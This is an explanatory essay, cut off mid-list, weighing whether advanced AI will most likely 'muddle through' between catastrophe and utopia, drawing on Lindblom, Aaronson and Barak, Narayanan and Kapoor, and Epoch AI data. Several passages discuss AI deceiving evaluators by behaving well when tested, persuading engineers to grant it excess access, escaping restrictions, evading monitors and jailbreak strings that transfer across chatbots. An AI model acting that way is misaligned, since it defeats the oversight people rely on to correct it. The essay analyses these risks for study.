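# Whether muddling through is the most likely outcome of advanced AI

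## What muddling through means, and what it takes to be the most likely outcome

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), "muddling through" is the expectation that advanced AI will bring neither catastrophe nor near-utopia. Those who hold this view expect a long, untidy period in which AI does much good and a fair amount of harm, governments and companies repair part of the harm once they have seen it, and humans stay in charge. A stronger form of the view holds that this is the most likely outcome of advanced AI. Much of the disagreement over that claim concerns technology and institutions, but some arises because "muddling through" and "most likely" each have more than one meaning.

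### Lindblom's method

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the phrase its technical sense in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", a 1959 article on how officials make policy. Theorists of administration recommended what he called the root method, in which an official first settles which values matter, then searches for the means that best serve them, taking every relevant factor into account. Lindblom thought this impossible for most complex problems because nobody has the knowledge, time or money. He argued that working officials instead use a branch method, or "successive limited comparisons". They compare a few policies that each differ slightly from the current one, and pick among them.

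*Muddling Through*, a University of Utah teaching page on the article, compares the two methods and shows that they differ from the first step. On the branch method, choosing goals and analysing policies are one activity. An official finds out how much she cares about low inflation and full employment when she has to choose between two budgets that trade a little of one for a little of the other, rather than by ranking the two goals in the abstract.

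Lindblom accepted that such comparisons leave out many possible consequences, and he relied on other people to notice them. He held that every important interest has a watchdog. He called the pushing and pulling among these watchdogs partisan mutual adjustment, and he thought it often takes in more of society's values than any single analyst could. In *Assessing incrementalism* (2011), a review of the theory half a century on, Leslie Pal traces this idea to the price system, where buyers and sellers reach a result that none of them planned.

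Lindblom defended small steps by arguing that nobody yet knows enough about the social world to avoid repeated mistakes, but that a policy-maker who moves gradually will at least avoid "serious lasting mistakes". He gave four reasons, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020) reprints. First, the policy-maker has learned from earlier steps of the same sort what further ones are likely to do. Second, he doesn't need to make predictions that go beyond anyone's knowledge, because he never expects a step to settle the problem. Third, he can test his forecast for each step when he takes the next one. Fourth, he can often correct a step that turns out badly fairly quickly.

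Early critics, including Yehezkel Dror and Amitai Etzioni, took this as an endorsement of conservative, piecemeal government. Lindblom replied in 1979, in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", that small changes add up, often to more than the participants notice. He also conceded that large changes were rare in the United States partly because of the power of business elites, and he distinguished small-step policy from partisan mutual adjustment, which happens wherever several parties share power, whether they take small steps or large ones.

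The promise that mistakes can be repaired quickly has held up worst. Pal points out that Lindblom conflated remedying a decision with reversing it, and that both become harder once people have built institutions and habits around the decision, an effect social scientists call path dependency. Lindblom's example of a reversible step was a traffic engineer who relieves congestion with a series of one-way streets. Pal replies that even a change that small soon has supporters who will resist its removal. Muddling through also requires a fair number of parties with roughly similar resources, each willing to lose one round because it expects another. Ian Lustick argued in 1980 that small-step policy becomes less likely where one set of actors has disproportionate control.

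Scholars never settled whether muddling through works, even in ordinary government. In *A Model of Muddling Through* (1995), Jonathan Bendor called the arguments "frustratingly inconclusive" and built a formal model in the hope of reviving them. In *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing* (2015), he judged that the evidence against complete analysis had grown stronger since 1959. He also judged that the full strategy Lindblom proposed in its place had almost disappeared, though its separate rules of thumb thrive in many applied fields. Anyone who applies Lindblom's work to AI therefore has a well-supported account of why comprehensive plans fail, but a much weaker case that small corrections succeed.

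### Method, path and outcome

Pal notes that Lindblom seemed to be both describing what officials do and praising it, and the phrase "muddling through" is still ambiguous. Applied to AI, it can refer to a method of coping with a problem by small, partial, repeated corrections, without a complete plan or solution. It can also refer to a path, the course of gains, harms and incomplete repairs over years, or to an outcome, the state of the world at some date.

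A muddled path does not require Lindblom's method. Companies that leap ahead with each new system and patch the damage afterwards will produce one while ignoring his advice against big jumps. A muddled path can also end well or badly. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, says in *Success without dignity* (2023) that he can at least picture people arriving at very powerful yet safe AI by measures that "could work", though he grants that anyone could easily name ways for them to fail. Raemon, in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from more favourable assumptions but guesses at a worse end, with most biological humans dead or dying out 10 to 80 years later.

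Raemon wants to refute the forecast that things get "complicated and messy, but we muddle through somehow", with an acceptable result. A commenter under the post defends muddling through but denies that it guarantees a good outcome, or even that it clearly makes one likely. The commenter doubts that anyone could plan something better, and gives the example of a person in 1712 who sees the first industrial steam engines, grasps that they will change the world and wants the change to go well. That person might foresee steam in mills, ships and trains, but not electricity, aircraft, nuclear weapons or the internet. A detailed plan for getting from the steam engine to a permanently good future would certainly have failed, the commenter argues, and any drastic change it did achieve would probably have done damage. The commenter also fears that a grand plan for AI would need a central power to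 carry it out, and that nobody could escape that power if it turned out cruel.

Raemon concedes much of this, admits to having no plan for long-term safeguards that doesn't look like muddling in some sense, and cites communism as a case where foresight about industrial society went wrong. But people can know something about the future without knowing the details. On Raemon's account, a person who watched the first steam train and failed to conclude that everything was about to change would have been entirely wrong about where things were heading. A rough sense of what is coming can rule out some courses of action, even when it isn't enough to choose among the rest.

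The commenter's position is respectable as advice, and it has defenders outside AI, such as the economist John Kay, who holds that a practical person must build outwards, step by step, from the current situation. But this advice does not support the forecast that muddling through is the most likely outcome. A doctor can recommend the best available treatment for a disease that usually kills. Conversely, someone may think a muddled future is by far the most probable and still believe that a more deliberate policy would have produced a better one.

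### A date and a test

As a forecast, muddling through has to be a claim about an outcome. In a middle outcome, the world has advanced AI at a stated date, humans are still in charge, and neither an existential catastrophe nor a near-utopia has occurred. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A terrible war or a decade of mass unemployment is therefore compatible with a middle outcome if the world recovers. Near-utopia is harder to define, but one workable definition is a world where AI has given people almost unlimited material abundance.

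How likely muddling through is depends heavily on the date chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that the world had a 3% chance each year of leaving the middle for good, whether upwards or downwards. The chance of still being there after n years would be 0.97^n, which is about 74% after ten years, 47% after twenty-five and 10% after seventy-five. Someone with these beliefs could call the middle likely over the next decade and very unlikely over the century. Two people who disagree about whether muddling through is likely may therefore hold the same beliefs but have different years in mind.

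"Still in charge" also needs a test, because a world can look normal after people have lost the ability to correct it. Writers on AI risk speak of a point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop AI systems from taking control if those systems tried. Elections, companies and courts might carry on for years beyond it. Judged by daily life alone, such a world would count as a middle outcome, even though its people had lost the ability to take another step after a bad one, which is what made Lindblom's method defensible. A better test is whether people could still shut down, replace or overrule the AI systems they depend on, with consequences they would accept.

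Most of the dispute is about what would keep the world inside these limits or push it out. One reason to expect muddling through is slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits after its invention. Another is a multipolar world, in which several developers or states hold comparable AI and none dominates. Supporters of the view also expect a steady run of partial fixes, which correct an observed failure without removing its underlying cause. Such fixes matter because nobody has a complete solution to alignment, the task of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend.

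Doubters have two main replies. The first is that recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a better one, might shorten the takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability) so much that there would be no time for repairs. The second is gradual disempowerment, in which humans could lose their influence by small steps, without any sudden change, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

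### Three meanings of "most likely"

A modal outcome is the most probable outcome in a given list, though its probability may be well under 50%. A majority outcome is more probable than all the others combined. A median outcome requires that the possibilities be ranked from worst to best. It is the outcome at which the running total of probabilities, starting from the worst, passes one half.

If someone gives catastrophe a 35% chance, the middle 40% and near-utopia 25%, the middle is the modal outcome. It is also the median, because the cumulative probability from worst to best rises from 35% to 75% across the middle. Yet this person thinks there is a 60% chance that the middle won't happen. Which outcome is modal also depends on how outcomes are grouped. A colleague with identical beliefs could divide the middle into worlds where AI progress stalls at an advanced level and worlds where AI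 becomes powerful but remains an ordinary technology, and catastrophe could then be the modal outcome.

| Outcome | Short list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome | 40% | |
| AI stalls | | 15% |
| Powerful but ordinary AI | | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 35% | 35% |
| Near-utopia | 25% | 25% |
| Modal outcome | Middle | Catastrophe |

Catastrophe now leads, though no belief has changed. If we instead divide the 35% for catastrophe into a sudden AI takeover (15%), gradual disempowerment (12%) and human misuse of AI (8%), and leave the middle whole, the middle leads again by a wide margin. Which outcome ranks first therefore depends heavily on how the list divides them.

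Majority claims do not depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. The middle has a total probability of 40% on both lists, so the claim that it is more likely than not is false on both. The median also depends less on the division than the mode does, but it can still mislead. If catastrophe and near-utopia each have a 45% chance, the median outcome is a middle that has only a 10% chance of happening. A modal claim is meaningful only once its author has fixed the list of outcomes, preferably before assigning any probabilities, and has a reason for grouping some futures together and keeping others apart.

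### Five worlds, and which of them are the middle

The best-known list comes from two computer scientists, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). In AI-Fizzle, AI stops progressing fairly soon, perhaps because costs climb so steeply with performance that humans stay cheaper and more reliable at most jobs. In Futurama, AI brings change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, people still use it as a tool, and the overall effect is strongly positive. AI-Dystopia has the same technology but a much worse society, with pervasive surveillance, mass job losses and a tiny enriched elite. In the remaining two, AI improves itself until it resembles an alien civilisation, which either treats humans with godlike benevolence (Singularia) or causes their extinction (Paperclipalypse).

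Futurama is clearly a middle outcome. Singularia and Paperclipalypse lie outside the middle, at opposite ends. AI-Dystopia is harder to classify. Humans remain in charge, if only a few of them, and a bad society that later generations can reform belongs in the middle. But Aaronson and Barak say that AI in this world takes away people's ability to refuse or subvert orders, historically a central tool against oppression. If that loss were permanent, the result could meet the definition of an existential catastrophe even without human extinction. AI-Fizzle is hard to classify because it may not involve advanced AI at all. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines it as the futures in which people never create transformative AI and the technology's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. A stall counts as a middle outcome only if it comes after AI has become advanced.

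The list also has no separate category for muddling through. Aaronson and Barak say that they concentrate on extreme cases, that the real future could be a mixture, and that humanity could move from one world to another over time. They add that some people might call a future Futurama and others call the same future AI-Dystopia, much as people disagree about the present. One of their readers, Malcolm S, complained that the list lacked a world of fast, dramatic change so mixed that its overall value is a matter of opinion. That is close to what most people mean by muddling through, but on this list it has to be divided between Futurama and AI-Dystopia. Metaculus put the list to forecasters in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). In August 2025 Futurama was leading with about 30%, which made it the most likely outcome in the forecast even though it was far short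 of a majority.

A stall and Futurama can be grouped under one heading because they exclude each other, so their probabilities add, but they need separate arguments. The case for a stall is that AI will be limited by rising costs, scarce data, or political refusal of the kind that many blame for the unrealised promise of nuclear power. The case for Futurama grants that AI will be very capable but holds that people can keep it within what Aaronson and Barak call an "operating envelope", which limits the harm even when a system behaves like an adversary. Evidence that AI is limited doesn't show that people can control capable systems. A year of rapid progress would weaken only the case for a stall, while repeated failures in which AI systems escape their restrictions would weaken only the case for Futurama.

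The difference can decide which outcome is most likely. The short list above gave the middle 40%, including 15% for a stall. If fast progress persuaded its author to cut the chance of a stall to 5%, and the author spread the freed ten points across the other possibilities in proportion to their size, catastrophe would rise to about 39%, near-utopia would rise to 28%, and the middle, including the stall, would fall to 33%. The middle would no longer be the most likely outcome, even though the author had no new evidence that powerful AI is hard to manage. To keep the middle most likely, the author would need a positive reason to think that people can live with strong AI systems and go on correcting them.

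## The case from slow adoption and institutional friction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known argument that people can live with strong AI and keep correcting it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as those technologies did, while people and organisations stay in control of it. They call this the median outcome and decline to put a probability on it. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it. If they are right, the middle outcome will hold for some decades, but not necessarily for the whole century.

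### Four stages, and the electric motor in each

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from its effects on society by describing four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws change so that people can make full use of them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists a separate measure of progress and separate limits on speed for each stage.

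| Stage | Example from AI | Measure of progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The last steps to a working product; a system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
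| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The electric motor went through all four stages. When Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, engineers already knew how to turn a shaft with electric current. Manufacturers then had to make motors robust and cheap enough to drive a mill. Many of the first factory owners to buy one put it where the steam engine had stood and used it to turn the same shafts and belts, and they gained little.

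The gains from electrification came once owners had rearranged the whole factory around the flow of production, which small motors at each machine made possible. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, who now had more autonomy. A better motor in 1895 would not have made these changes for them. Firms in one industry after another had to find the right arrangement by experiment. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, the benefits did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's station opened.

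Safety concerns can also lengthen the time it takes to turn an AI method into a product. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving lets a company test on harder roads, which provide better data. That process took more than two decades because a mistake on a real street can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little. Test results can also be misleading. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own trials, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect the infection.

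### The premise that carries the weight

Put as premises, the economic argument runs as follows.

1. AI does good and harm when people deploy it, rather than when a developer builds it.
2. Law, liability, organisation and the need to learn in use limit how fast people deploy it where the stakes are high.
3. Better models do not remove those limits.
4. So the large effects take decades, and people have many chances to correct course along the way.

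Most people would accept the first premise for medicine, law or manufacturing, but it fails for any system that does damage during training or testing, before anyone has decided to deploy it.

The claim that adoption is slow has good support, at least for AI up to 2025. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They add that people can have a tool without using it much. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), an interview study, found many such organisations stuck in long pilot phases. Eight interviewees described inertia, which they attributed to caution, uneven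 technical skill and governance that moves far more slowly than AI. These organisations struggle to hire AI engineers, though, so their experience is a poor guide to that of a bank or a software company.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Without it, the first two describe only current AI, and a good enough system could remove the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tell readers in the guide that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. They say the same of AI that improves AI, which they think would meet the same external limits.

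Narayanan and Kapoor give examples from radiology, law and air traffic control. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan replies that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and he does not attribute this to any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Law may be another case. If AI helps both sides in a dispute draft faster, each can send the other more documents, and the client saves nothing. Air traffic control still runs largely on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor maintained their position in 2026, arguing in June that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, and in August that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Their prediction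 about software engineers rests on the third premise. By writing "yet", they accept that the August finding could change.

But the premise holds better for some limits than for others. Some limits come from defects in the model itself. A hospital that distrusts a tool because it misses sepsis will trust one that doesn't, and people learn to use a product faster when it needs less checking. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, interprets its argument as resting partly on the view that current models are less useful than their benchmark scores suggest. To that extent, better models do speed up adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves show when they note that large language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build.

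Other limits lie outside the model. A clinical trial of a slowly progressing disease takes years, however clever its designers are. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, where no model can read it. Courts and legislatures set their own timetables, and a company with a better model still has to persuade them. The third premise looks sound for limits like these.

Friction also slows some users much more than others. Fraudsters, unlike hospitals, don't have to wait for a regulator, and they can tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten. The argument from friction is therefore strongest for the ordinary economy and weakest for misuse. Slow adoption could even make misuse worse if the hospitals and water companies under attack are the slowest to adopt AI for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger and want governments to help defenders adopt AI faster.

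The fourth step is that slow effects give people time to correct mistakes, and that people will use that time. The evidence for these two claims differs. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced rules that halted trading when prices moved too far. By contrast, researchers still dispute the harms of social media, which are hard to trace to any one product, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport, where a crash is visible and blame is fairly clear, and others to resemble social media.

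Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the harm they do, and they oppose passing laws now to address a hypothetical superintelligence. According to a review of their work in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, they consider such laws premature because the laws would aim at the wrong targets. Their position is close to Lindblom's advice and has the same weakness that critics found in it. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. If that reluctance lasts, the decades of slow adoption will pass without the repairs that were supposed to be made in that time.

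### AI among older institutions

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, offer a deeper reason to think that better models won't remove institutional limits. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they class AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy. Each lets people with limited knowledge coordinate on a huge scale by giving them simplified summaries, such as prices or census categories, of a world that nobody can fully grasp.

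Every summary leaves something out, and the omission usually helps some people at the expense of others. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the scheme looked purely technical.

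Farrell and Shalizi disagree with enthusiasts who expect AI to replace officials with software that carries out a leader's orders exactly. They argue that much of an official's work is choosing between aims that share no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to weigh reviving the economy against immediate help for the unemployed. Anyone can ask a language model to balance the two, but people have no agreed way to score its answer and so no general way to train it to give better ones. Farrell and Shalizi cite Lindblom because officials settle many such choices through the mutual adjustment he described rather than through orders from the top.

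If that is right, institutional friction is partly disagreement about what to do, which more capable models will not settle. In an earlier newsletter, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell argues that technology spreads slowly because it requires social and economic changes, and people fight over which changes to make and who should benefit. This supports the third premise better than the factory example does, but it also makes the limits less permanent than they seem, because one side can win.

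Farrell and Shalizi write that one of them asked someone close to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's programme for cutting federal agencies, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at any task) would arrive in 2026. A belief about future AI can evidently help remove institutional limits before the AI exists.

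They also warn that AI could make mistakes harder to correct. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which makes them worse in rare or new situations, and a model's output may not show that it is dealing with one. An official who comes across an odd case can revise her understanding of the rule, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. Governments have failed to notice their mistakes without AI too. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. An institution that relies on AI summaries could be slow to change and also slow to see that something has gone wrong.

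Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict how this will turn out, but they tentatively bet that leaders will control an AI-assisted bureaucracy less tightly than its critics fear or its promoters hope. They give good reasons to expect a mess, but much weaker reasons to expect that people will fix it.

### Control without solved alignment

Slow economic change would not by itself keep humans in charge, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate case for human control. They break the fear of losing control into two steps: AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and powerful systems then act against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable and rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may grow indefinitely, but propose to use the financial controls, safety rules and access limits that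 already surround important decisions to keep AI systems from acquiring much power. They say in the guide that control without alignment does not even seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

They give two main reasons. The first is that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has done well at less important ones. If a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as it can and steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. The second is that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Waymo, the cautious company, leads the self-driving car industry and has the best safety record, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But these are only a few firms, and the pattern may not hold in industries where failures become public less quickly.

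The first reason also has a gap, because it holds only if good behaviour when the stakes are low predicts good behaviour when they are high. A system that behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested would pass every stage and still be dangerous at the last one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve detection as well as deception. That forecast may be correct, but the history of factories and dynamos offers no evidence about whether detection will outpace deception.

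They also exclude military AI from their analysis, because its capabilities are secret and its dynamics unusual. This is reasonable in an essay on the economy, but the exclusion matters more for anyone arguing that humanity will avoid an existential catastrophe, since armies are among the organisations most likely to give AI systems dangerous powers under pressure from a rival.

They also don't claim to have shown that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is low. They call it "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The impact was speculative before those measurements, but that was not a reason to ignore it.

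Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments overlap little once a reader grants a few premises, chiefly that superintelligence is impossible or incoherent. A person can therefore accept the economic argument alone. The 2026 essay on government intervention replies to a writer who does this. He finds the economic record so far consistent with a normal general-purpose technology, but he is far more pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thinks that AI's capacity to develop unexpected abilities justifies restrictions on what companies may release. His position is consistent, and because an economy can absorb AI slowly for twenty years and then suffer a catastrophe, the middle outcome requires both arguments to hold.

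### Two predictions

The safety argument depends on the claim that AI will not become much more capable than people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess, where a machine wins by calculating faster than any human can. They suggest that in many other fields, most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and trained people are already close to the best performance possible. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people who work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. They say they do not know how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasters or limited patience in persuaders.

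An AI system has since become the first to win a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that humans also enter. This is evidence against the first prediction, but weaker than it sounds. A common measure of forecasting error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the best probability anyone could give an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1−p) + (q−p)². The first term is error that no forecaster can avoid. For an event with a true chance of 70%, it is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60% adds only 0.01.

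A perfect forecaster would therefore finish ahead of this one over enough questions, yet cut the error by less than 5%. A small, steady advantage can win a tournament, but the prediction was about a meaningful advantage over trained teams. Finishing first among separate entrants does not establish that the winner would beat a good team pooling its judgements. The software's lead may also come partly from updating its forecasts more persistently than people do, and Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much to allow for human failings such as impatience. The prediction has survived so far, though it is weaker, and repeated wins against trained teams on geopolitical questions would refute it.

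The result on persuasion is stronger counterevidence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Both groups are trained humans, and a nearly threefold difference is hard to explain as a minor human failing.

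The second prediction still stands if read literally. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity of their own accord. By the same reasoning, a donation to a canvasser does not go against the donor's interest. They set the condition that people must act against their own interest before the new result appeared, so they did not invent it to explain that result. A direct test would have to ask people for something they would normally refuse because it harms them.

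Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction has held up much worse than the prediction itself. They named persuasion as a field in which humans were probably near the limit, but this was wrong for two forms of it. They also wrote that control would be easier if worries about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. An AI system can get more access than it should have without persuading an engineer to act against what she sees as her own interest. It only has to convince her that the access is safe.

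## The case from many competing developers and repeated partial fixes

If an AI system persuades an engineer to give it more access than it should have, the damage it can do depends partly on how capable other developers' systems are. If its developer is far ahead, perhaps nobody can stop it. But if several other developers have systems about as good, a bank or a government can use those systems to find the intruder, fix the vulnerabilities it exploited and shut it out. Many people who expect a middle outcome are counting on having several comparable developers. They argue that in a multipolar world, no developer gains a decisive lead, attackers and defenders have similar tools, and others can contain a single bad system or bad actor.

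People who expect muddling through usually add an argument from history. Societies have lived with dangerous technologies by fixing them after each failure, and the fixes have rarely needed to be perfect. Containment supports this argument because it gives people time to make the fixes.

### How close the developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

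This count makes the race look closer than it was, because it tracks models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so one company led for more than six months. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. But different companies were sometimes nearly tied. In June 2026, the two highest scores were 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

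Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. This method favors open models, because it counts one as level with an older closed model unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be wider, because developers of open models seem to tune them harder to public benchmarks and because leading companies do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares results on public and private benchmarks, estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

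The field is also less international than "multipolar" suggests. According to Epoch, every model to reach the top since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, finds this kind of record reassuring in a 2026 column for Mint. He writes that a leading company might gain a month or two, but its rivals can hire its staff and may find techniques that let them overtake it. He finds it implausible that any winner will dominate forever, unless it disables or destroys its competitors. People who fear a decisive lead have that exception in mind, and a company or government with a temporary advantage might be tempted to use it that way.

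A lag of a few months is also reassuring only while progress continues at its present speed. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind is half as capable as the leader. If the doubling time fell to one month, as it might if AI took over AI research, the same lag would leave the follower with a sixteenth of the leader's capability.

### What containment needs

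Rival developers can also limit the power of one another's owners. Boaz Barak, co-author of the five-worlds list, makes this point central to *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the ways AI could turn out badly. He thinks a future in which either AI or a small unelected group controls humanity would be bad even if people were rich. He is therefore wary of any measure that gives more control to a supposedly good AI, reduces competition among AI providers or limits advanced systems to a chosen few. He would keep safety restrictions narrow and aim them at measurable risks. He warns that even a pause in development could entrench the current leaders, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that had tested weapons before it.

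Barak works at OpenAI, which benefits from light restrictions, but he writes in a personal capacity, and his argument would also count against OpenAI if the company pulled far ahead of its rivals. The argument gives a good reason not to assume that fewer developers would be safer, but it does not show that having many is safe, which would require that their failures be independent and that defence keep pace with attack.

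Different developers' mistakes are probably not independent, because they build their models in similar ways. They train on much of the same text and then reward answers that people approve of. They read one another's papers, and staff who move between companies help followers catch up but also spread the leader's mistakes. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found strings of seemingly meaningless text that bypassed the safety training of openly available models, and many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots from several companies. They worked far more often on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, perhaps because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's output. This suggests that rivals' models share some flaws but not all, and that models derived from a common source probably share more.

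Barak gives one reason to hope that AI systems can still check each other. He describes the misbehavior of today's models as "bounded misalignment". A model may follow an instruction literally and miss its point, or break an obvious rule to finish a task, but it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated aim. If that holds, a model doing a job won't conspire with a second model monitoring it, and each extra monitor adds a chance of catching a failure. Barak says he is not trying to prove this, and he can't rule out that scheming will appear in more capable systems. Two models can also miss the same failures without conspiring, in which case the extra monitor adds little.

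He is fairly confident about defence in computer security. Software is full of holes because companies earn more from new features than from fixing old ones, and because a small hospital cannot pay specialists to install every patch. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can do both, and the hospital can have a virtual security team on duty all night. He concedes that attackers may adopt the tools first, so defenders could have a few bad years before they benefit.

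Barak is much less sure about biological weapons. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as knowledge, which makes an attack harder, but open models keep improving, and he expects that developers won't always be able to block access to dangerous advice. He sees refusals by AI models as a way to gain time for better defences, such as early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. On the estimates above, refusals probably gain less than a year.

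Where attack has the advantage, extra developers increase the risk. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of releasing a system that lets someone start a pandemic, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Having several independent developers protects people when the others can contain one developer's failure, but when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, each extra developer only adds another chance of one.

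The containment argument also deals with one bad system at a time. Barak guesses that if AI goes badly wrong, no single event will be to blame. He calls this outcome a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which grew from many structural causes and one trigger. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a slowdown in building data centres makes computing power scarce. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security, China starts a secret programme of its own, and one side eventually decides to strike while it is ahead. The world could survive each step by itself, and one of the steps, the restriction on new models, is an attempted repair.

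### Several imperfect safeguards

The philosopher Stefan Schubert, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), argues that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Forecasters also don't clearly separate predictions from warnings. Someone who says that computers will fail at midnight on 31 December 1999 may mean that they will fail unless programmers fix them, and the prediction can prompt the programmers to do so. Schubert thinks this bias may make people who study existential risk somewhat too pessimistic.

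Commenters on the post replied with disasters that people did walk into, among them the First World War, the Titanic and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert answered that he had never denied such cases, only that people expect more of them than occur. Nobody in the exchange had a representative sample of old predictions, which is what the claim needs. In response to the comments he added a list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely:

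- the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react;
- the people who could act cannot clearly see whether it will happen;
- it seems less pressing than their immediate concerns;
- conflict or free-riding stands in the way;
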